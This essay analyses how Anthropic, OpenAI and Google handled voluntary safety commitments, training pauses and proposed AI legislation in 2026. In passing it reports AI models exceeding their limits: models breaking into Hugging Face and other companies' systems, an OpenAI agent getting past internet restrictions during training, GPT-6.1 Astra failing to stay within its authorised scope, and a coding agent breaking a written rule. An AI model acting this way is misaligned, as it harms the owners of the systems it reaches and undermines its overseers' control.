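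Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and committed to maintaining them whatever its rivals did. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the company said it would publicly grade its progress toward them. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival that had more effective safeguards, if it could do so at a comparable cost.

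Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had proved vague. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had taken precautions anyway, but a company that isn't sure its own model has crossed a threshold can't easily persuade others to act.

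The second reason was that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The third was that no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had called the strictest of its five security levels "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

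These are fair reasons, but they don't equally support dropping the pause. Vague thresholds are a reason to write better ones. An impossible security standard is harder to use as a reason, because under the old policy Anthropic was supposed to stop if it couldn't build a required safeguard. The argument for continuing has to rest on competition. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that if it paused while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

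They also say the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A lab may be more honest about a danger if admitting it doesn't have such consequences.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its model added only a little to the existing danger. For example, if ten labs each run a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is 18.3%. If one lab stops, it falls to 16.6%. Each of the ten labs can therefore truthfully say that its own model adds less than two percentage points.

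The new policy puts a check on this temptation but doesn't remove it. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because a model adds little to the total risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, must approve the report.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but became more positive as they studied it, mainly because of the reports and the roadmap. They still thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have alarmed people in a way no report can. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new transparency, and noted that Anthropic would mostly be assessing its own work. They also argued that Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation, given its own reasoning.

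They say they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If informed readers didn't believe the promise, dropping it probably changed Anthropic's conduct less than critics feared. But that hardly excuses the promise, since Williams and Freund say Anthropic had let people think it was binding and hadn't corrected them, and some of those people then lost trust in its other commitments.

The change is evidence for the market explanation, which predicted that labs would loosen commitments as these began to constrain them. Anthropic had kept the third-level safeguards, which it said it could introduce at reasonable cost, but it changed the policy before reaching the levels where the cost might have been much higher. However, it made the change openly and had already paid for safeguards such as its biological filters. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling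 Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

### The record of delays

What a company does can be better or worse than what it promises. Anthropic and OpenAI held back the following models, training runs and training environments between 2022 and early December 2026:

| What the company held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Claude | Summer 2022 to March 2023 | Fear of setting off a race |
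| Claude Mythos | February to June 2026 | The model's skill at hacking |
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Two weeks in August 2026, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in and fears about GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer of 2026 | Break-ins during its own tests |
| Most training and tool use of OpenAI's strongest models | From late September 2026 | An agent that got round limits on internet access |
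| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | Internal tests |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 | Higher standards for security and alignment |

The three pauses that followed incidents are weaker evidence of a company's values than the preventive delays. Any firm whose product had just broken into someone else's computers would stop to find out why, if only for legal reasons. When the delay was preventive, the company could have carried on without anyone outside knowing that it had considered stopping.

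Delaying a training run sets a lab back more than delaying a release. Either delay loses sales, but a lab that withholds a finished model can still use it for research, while a lab that delays training also loses some progress.

### Two models held back from release

Anthropic's delay of the first Claude was preventive. The company gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, though nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how valuable that chance was. OpenAI was also holding back a stronger model, GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic released Claude. But between those dates OpenAI started the race with ChatGPT, which used an older model.

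Anthropic gave up more by delaying Mythos, because by 2026 it had a large business to lose. It announced the model in April but gave access only to selected organisations until the general release in June. Outsiders can't check Amodei's estimate of how much of its lead Anthropic gave up. Its sales more than doubled in the quarter that contained most of the delay, so any loss was small compared with its growth. Withholding a model only works if the company can keep it secure, and according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a very critical post by a software developer, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

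Even so, I think Mythos is the best example of costly restraint in the table. Anthropic had a finished product that was probably the strongest in the world and customers who would have paid for it. It waited about four months, and no accident had forced it to.

### The pauses after the break-ins

OpenAI acted in stages after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in the unreleased Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet its stricter controls, Reuters reported. On 18 August it announced it had stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

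OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after that run restarted. Any commercial harm from the pauses was hard to see. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites data from the expenses company Ramp showing that Astra soon had about 13% of the business spending on AI that Ramp tracked, while Claude Fable had about 8%. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models, customers spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic for the first time in over two and a half years.

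These figures cover particular groups of customers, and some investors told Reuters that Anthropic's lead among large companies was safe. But the figures show how fast a lab can lose business to a better model. In such a market, the effect of a six-week delay may depend on whether a rival launches a new model during that time.

Anthropic's pause came partly from its own review of past tests. It had suspended its cyber evaluations in July, before OpenAI announced any halt in training. On 31 August it reported that it had also paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and he thought companies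 still seemed to lack serious preventive controls to put in place during the extra time.

Adler's complaint about controls soon looked justified at OpenAI, where an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use (broadly defined) for its most capable models and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. That is the broadest pause in the table. By mid-November OpenAI was arranging for METR to look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run so far, so it had probably resumed training by then or was about to.

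GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Reuters, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI made this preventive decision a week after an incident that had given it good reason to worry. Safety and commercial interest both favoured delay, because few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its authority on their systems. OpenAI deserves credit for running the test and acting on it, which it hadn't done with the sycophantic update of 2025, but it may have lost less by waiting than it would have by releasing a bad product.

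Anthropic was under pressure to release a new model soon. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. A week later, three people told Reuters that the company was considering a new model to counter Astra's momentum before its stock market listing. One of them said that safety was part of the deliberations. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

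The essay called for a slowdown that others would join, so the launch didn't strictly contradict it, and Anthropic had presumably been developing Opus 5.5 for months. But a company that put a high value on holding back, even alone, had a good chance to show it that month. Anthropic instead met a rival's strong release with a release of its own.

### The training run that moved to January

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic also held back the general release of some newer models until it got better at detecting misuse.

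Mathur reports that Amodei called the six weeks substantial because the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all of it.

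The growth of Anthropic's revenue gives a rough ceiling on the cost. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter, so late models could be expensive. Yeni Safak puts revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 45%. If growth continued at that rate and the delay pushed all of it back by six weeks of a 13-week quarter, revenue at any later date would be lower by

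1 − 1.45^(−6/13) ≈ 16%.

At the third quarter's rate of sales, that would be about $11 billion a year. The true cost is probably much smaller, because growth was already slowing, existing models stay on sale and some research continued. It also won't be visible for a while, because a model whose pretraining was due to start in November would not normally have reached customers until well into 2027.

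The delay is hard to verify from outside. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. But it still argues that Anthropic did move something, because the company disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. METR's embedded assessors could presumably confirm the dates publicly if Anthropic let them.

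The two accounts of the delay differ slightly. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the prospectus described a delay of more than a month to protect the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft. Amodei's essay added alignment as a purpose. Any company with a trillion-dollar valuation would want protection against theft, so the alignment work matters more here. Anthropic hasn't said how it divided the six weeks between the two, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was for alignment.

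### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also said it would try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During this time it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use.

This slows the company by much less than 14 days, because researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work *r* times as fast as the old one. In 14 days with the old model they do 14 days' worth of work, and with the new one they would have done 14*r*. The wait therefore sets them back by

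14 × (1 − 1/*r*)

days. If the new model makes research 20% faster, the setback is about 2.3 days for each generation. If it doubles the speed, the setback is seven days. So the rule costs very little as long as each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and it matters more if self-improvement takes off, which is when Anthropic most wants a brake.

There is some evidence that the loop is already running. Tech Trenches reports that METR found capability on well-specified tasks at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that around 80% of the acceleration probably came from the company's own use of AI, though it found the evidence from staff hard to interpret.

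The developer behind Tech Trenches objects to the rule on practical grounds. He runs coding agents every day under written instructions, and one twice broke a rule he had written in capital letters. He notes that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability work and what counts as safety work, and that nobody has promised to log which jobs used the new model. I think he is right, but the missing check would take little work to add. An assessor who can see how the company uses its computers could look for capability jobs running on a model less than 14 days old.

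### Promising little and doing somewhat more

The delay looks odd next to what Anthropic had told investors. According to Yeni Safak, the company warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress "relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals didn't, but that the rest of Amodei's programme for pacing the frontier had to apply across the industry. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve recursive self-improvement.

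Anthropic had already taken this position in June 2026. According to Scientific American, it raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown or pause and said that the leading labs would have to take part for it to hold. Tech Trenches described that as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

In its prospectus, Anthropic refused to promise unilateral restraint but disclosed that it was practising a limited amount of it by delaying its own training run. The later essay therefore didn't reverse what investors had read.

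Two readings of this fit the dates, one sensible and one less flattering. Williams and Freund explain that under version 3.0, Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. In the three-month example, a leader can wait six weeks and stay in front, but it could lose everything by promising to wait as long as necessary. On the sensible reading, a company in that position would delay briefly when it could do so safely and promise nothing. On the less flattering reading, a company about to list its shares doesn't want to frighten investors with open-ended promises, and once it has listed, it can present a delay they already know about as leadership.

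Amodei has since come close to making an open-ended promise again. In his November essay he rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also promised to stop if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build it safely, or of how he would find out if it couldn't. The 2023 policy at least included thresholds and tests meant to detect this, while the new promise relies on Amodei's judgement.

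Restraint has not won back Anthropic's critics either, and it has done little for the company's reputation. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus by then.

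### What the rivals did

Google was releasing models throughout this period. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted commentary hostile to Amodei, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents, a market where Anthropic earns much of its money. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

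There is no good public evidence that Google won customers because Anthropic or OpenAI held back. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it left a gap in October that Google could have filled, but the spending figures from Ramp and OpenRouter date from September and compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Anthropic left a smaller gap because it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so its customers had new models to buy while the training run was delayed. Google may gain more in 2027, when Anthropic's delayed model would otherwise have been on sale.

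Google doesn't appear to have announced a training pause in 2026, even though, according to a Wall Street Journal headline carried by The Straits Times, Gemini had also broken into three companies' systems. Hassabis had supported Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Like Anthropic, Google could say that it favoured slowing down if everyone did, but saw no reason to go first.

OpenAI answered Amodei within hours on 30 November. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. They said the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and they asked other labs to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches, the statement specified no number, date or enforcement body. OpenAI announced no delay of its own.

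OpenAI and Anthropic paused close together in the summer, more likely because of the break-ins than because one copied the other. Anthropic began checking its own tests because of OpenAI's accident, before OpenAI had announced a pause.

Restricted release is the most likely example of a rival following a company that held back. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations in April, and OpenAI did something similar with Astra in September. Business Today reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. However, OpenAI had written in 2025 that it might limit risky models to trusted users, so it had the idea well before Mythos. Restricting access is also the cheapest way to hold back, because the company can still charge the customers it lets in and use the model itself.

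Amodei thinks good practices can spread through hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them this. That may well work for publishing research or giving evaluators access, which a rival can copy without falling far behind. But a rival that copies a six-week delay gives up the six weeks it would otherwise have gained, and losing a few candidates is unlikely to outweigh that.

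As of early December, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have delayed a training run because Anthropic had. They had only a few days to respond to Amodei's essay, but the prospectus had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier.

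## From company example to rules for every developer

In the last step of the convergence argument, a careful company shows that a practice is feasible, and lawmakers then require it of the companies that didn't follow. A rival that won't copy a six-week delay out of admiration might accept one if the law required it.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, explained why the voluntary stage might have to come first. Lawmakers who wrote detailed rules too early might write bad ones, but waiting for research on AI's risks to mature could take decades. He compared companies' early safety commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough first version released to find and fix faults. Policymakers could encourage this process while learning from it. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic.

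Companies may not keep disclosing their safety tests voluntarily, however. In a June 2025 newspaper article, covered in CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, Amodei argued that the law might have to keep them doing so, because their incentives could change as models became more powerful.

Both the theory and the market explanation predict that a company that already pays for tests and safeguards will ask for laws that make its rivals pay for them too, so such requests alone can't show which explanation is right.

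### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, about how little anyone understands the systems the labs are building. He also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting startups.

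The charge describes something that happens in other industries. If complying with a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 4% for one with sales of $500 million. The larger company might welcome the law even if it did nothing for safety.

Amodei replied a week later that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had no reason to damage startups because they were among its most important customers. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their fears. He also reported a different complaint from the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's employees were sincere but thought that by building AI anyway, the company made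 it seem acceptable for anybody to do so.

The exemption is a good answer to the charge as it applies to startups, but not as it applies to large rivals, since a law modelled on what Anthropic already does will cost Meta or xAI more than it costs Anthropic. But the race to the top is supposed to have that effect, so a company's support for a law it already obeys reveals little about its motives. Its response to rules that would constrain it is more informative.

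### California, New York and Congress

The first serious test was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. In July Anthropic asked legislators not to let the state enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred, arguing that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It also opposed the bill's plan for a new agency. Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying that such rules should come from the federal government, and Google also objected. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

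Of the three companies, Anthropic was the most favourable to the legislation, but it first got legislators to weaken the part that would have constrained it most.

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the bill's main requirements are that large developers publish their safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, saying that federal rules would be better but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed up to similar federal or European ones.

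Nathan Calvin, whose organisation Encode had backed SB 53, said that OpenAI had sent a sheriff's deputy to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about the bill. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had taken Musk's side in his lawsuit against the company.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. After the legislature passed it in June 2025, Clark complained that its fines could hurt smaller companies, and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, denied this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for the final version and asked for a federal law.

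| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Objected |
| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Sought a way to comply through other rules | No public endorsement found |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Criticised the first version, supported the last | Supported the last version | No public endorsement found |
| Federal law overriding state law | Only with a strong federal standard | Asked for it in March 2025 | Asked for it in March 2025 |

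The last row concerns federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 House Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, while proposing little to replace the state laws. Amodei publicly opposed the ban as "far too blunt an instrument", and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to one.

Political donations split along roughly the same lines. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules. It made Bores its first target when he ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Mowshowitz notes that Meta put $65 million into politics and later took back $25 million. Google DeepMind's leaders don't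 appear to have funded anything comparable.

Brockman donated personally, and OpenAI is not responsible for everything the fund does. Still, OpenAI's president was paying for a campaign against the sponsor of a law that OpenAI said it supported. Candidates and customers can easily see a company's statement of support, but fewer people read political funds' filings.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes how the government could have stopped a dangerous model under it:

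1. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, assess the labs. A lab can pay its own evaluator as long as the pay doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of the listed kinds must report it to the department within 72 hours.
3. The department asks a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. It can't do so itself, and no other federal agency can either.
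4. The judge can act only if the model poses a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger has to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

The draft would also have required safety frameworks, public reports on new models and whistleblower protections. In return, it would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

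Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced that summer. He found that Anthropic's draft had stronger transparency rules, overrode more state law and had weaker enforcement. He suspected that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, called the bill "astonishingly bad".

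Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was kinder to the bill, which he thought was pretty reasonable and more than other labs had offered. He preferred some of its rules on auditors to those in the FRONTIER Act, but found it weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write new rules. He suggested there was a decent reason for this, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse those powers.

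Anthropic had reason to worry about this. The Pentagon had blacklisted it early in the year. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export restrictions led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on June 12, and that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30. These events may well explain why Anthropic wanted a judge involved, but they don't explain why it wanted to override state laws on audits and incident reports, since those laws gave the president no power over the company.

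Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced. He said the draft translated ideas Anthropic had advocated for months and didn't include everything it wanted. He made four main points:

- Any override of state law should be narrow, and Anthropic would revise the text to leave states a larger role.
- A court should be able to act quickly in an emergency, but the power to halt a model also needed protection against abuse.
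- The thresholds came from California law, though it was probably time to reconsider them.
- The draft already reflected the summer's incidents, because it let a court halt a lab's internal use of a model and required labs to report models that broke out and reached outside systems.

Mowshowitz accepted that the power over internal use was a big improvement, but he objected that a government facing a possibly irreversible danger should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He also noted that the Hugging Face break-in would have fallen below the damage thresholds.

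The word "imminent" may be a bigger problem than the size of the thresholds. A model with a 1% chance of helping somebody kill a million people would cause 10,000 deaths on average, 200 times the threshold of 50. But a judge might reasonably decide that a 1% chance isn't an imminent danger.

Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress* says the draft contradicted Anthropic's June position that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Strictly speaking, it didn't, because the draft was for a federal law. The dispute is over whether that law was strong, which was hard to argue when there was a stronger bill in the House.

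### A waiting period and a power to block

In September, Amodei had already proposed more ambitious measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Labs would accept embedded evaluators, companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States would then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. He thought proposals for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, since the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He thought researchers could learn a lot from current models, and that even an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

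He also warned that some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so labs can't simply agree to slow down together.

The second essay, published on 30 November, turned this into five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details. Besides risk assessments and embedded evaluators, Amodei wanted compulsory testing by the government or an approved outsider, with a power to block models. He also wanted a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to improve its successors, which the regulator could extend. These principles differ from the October draft in several ways:

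| | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The authorities, under a clear procedure |
| Grounds | Imminent danger above a fixed threshold | Unacceptable risk, or capability without matching safeguards |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | States can go further in most areas |
| Self-improvement | No waiting period | 60 to 90 days |

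The change in the second row matters most. The draft would have required the government to show that a disaster was close, while the fifth principle would require it to show only that a model had passed a capability threshold and that its safeguards hadn't kept up. Amodei also insisted that complying with the law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause by carelessness.

By the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's own 14-day rule, waiting 60 to 90 days sets a lab back only 10 to 15 days if each new model makes research 20% faster, and 30 to 45 days if each one doubles the speed. If each model helps to build the next, a lab can go through no more than about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait, however good the models get. The 14-day rule would allow 26. A regulator would also have to define what counts as a much more capable model, or a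 lab could avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into many small ones.

Amodei was therefore asking for a law that required a longer wait than Anthropic was prepared to impose on itself. One would expect this from a company that thinks waiting is valuable but dangerous if its competitors don't wait too, though critics can also call it hypocrisy. It fits the capture theory less well, because a wait before self-improvement would most hold back the labs with the best models.

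Mowshowitz supported the position on state law and lawsuits but doubted that the first two principles would constrain labs at all. Labs already test their models, and he couldn't see how to specify a risk report in a way that would stop an unwilling company from gaming it. He pointed out that Anthropic itself had written one framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for real use.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed permanently outlawing AI too powerful for people to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Casar.

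The politics had become more favourable to regulation by then. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that their leaders want an AI bill, although the White House may resist. Writing an essay also takes much less work than writing a bill. Exame (2026) reports that Anthropic's public roadmap sets a deadline of 15 January for a policy framework on pacing. The framework should show how much of its November position Anthropic keeps when it sets out the details.

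### A limit based on how well models predict

A limit on capability needs some way to measure capability. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one based on pretraining. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

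*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*).

Lower values are better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*, and *e* to the power −*L* is the model's typical probability for the right token (strictly, the geometric mean). The table's values of *L* come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, and the last column is calculated from them, assuming natural logarithms.

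| Model or ability | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: fluent conversation | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Major advances in hacking and mathematics | below 0.80 | above 45% |
| Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Further unknown abilities expected | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

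Pachocki proposed that labs agree on a limit, based on this and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He thought AI could help produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he didn't expect safety work to speed up as much.

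According to Mint's *Explained*, he acknowledged four weaknesses:

- Labs use different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- The score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out advances made after pretraining, including reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and small gains may matter more as models approach it.

Models' scores are hard to compare partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. A model that divides the passage into 250 tokens has a loss per token of 0.80, while one that divides it into 200 tokens has a loss per token of 1.00. Mustafa Suleyman, now at Microsoft, suggested dividing the loss by bytes instead, which removes this difference. Microsoft was able to publish a directly comparable score of 0.819 for one of its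 models because it had OpenAI's test data and used the same tokens.

The unknown lowest score is harder to deal with. A model that improves from 0.70 to 0.68 eliminates a fifth of the removable error if the lowest score is 0.60, but only a twentieth if it is 0.30.

The most serious weakness of a limit based on perplexity score is that the score leaves out reasoning. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If labs had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, they could still have built nearly everything OpenAI released in those years. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage labs to shift effort to later stages of training. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover those stages, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither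 a first limit nor a date.

Even so, Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the scores as a natural basis for limits and hoped other companies would follow. Anthropic had not published its own scores by early December. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may be part of the reason. The company was in the quiet period after its stock market listing until 14 December, and anything it disclosed could expose it to lawsuits. If he is right, raising money through the listing made it harder for Anthropic to coordinate with its rivals on safety.

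A week after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* explained why the company wanted limits on superintelligence. It argued that AI should empower people, which is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how far it surpasses them. It also argued that competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power. A limit that applied to every lab would fit both arguments, because the labs could still compete within it.

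### Google DeepMind and the White House accord

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published its own proposal for a shared limit. Hassabis has talked about a prisoners' dilemma more than the other labs' leaders have, but his lab has offered the least detail about how to get out of it. He has supported international oversight for years. In 2023 he suggested starting with a body like the UN's climate panel and perhaps later adding an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also backed Amodei's September essay.

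Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, along with Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The signatories promised internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator and a board committee to oversee safety. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Published accounts mention no limit on capabilities, no waiting period and no power to block a model. A company that falsely claimed to be following the accord might face legal trouble for misleading customers or investors, but a signatory could lawfully stop following it.

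Amodei welcomed the accord. According to the Greek site InfoCom (2026), he argued that the public would be in danger if even one company broke its voluntary commitments.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield analysed this kind of problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). All three worked with OpenAI at the time, and Askell later joined Anthropic. They identified five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate on safety:

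- *High trust*: it expects the others to cooperate.
- *Shared upside*: it gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
- *Low exposure*: it loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- *Low advantage*: it gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.
- *Shared downside*: it does badly if nobody cooperates.

Some invented numbers show how the conditions interact. Suppose two labs each get 6 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Each lab then gets 2 more by racing, whatever the other does. Now suppose evaluators expose cheating quickly, so a lab that races alone gets only 5. If a lab thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it expects 6*p* from holding back and 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back when *p* is above two thirds. Trust in the rival can now change the lab's decision, which it couldn't do in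 the first case. If the law instead takes 3 from any lab that races, each lab does better by holding back, whatever its rival does.

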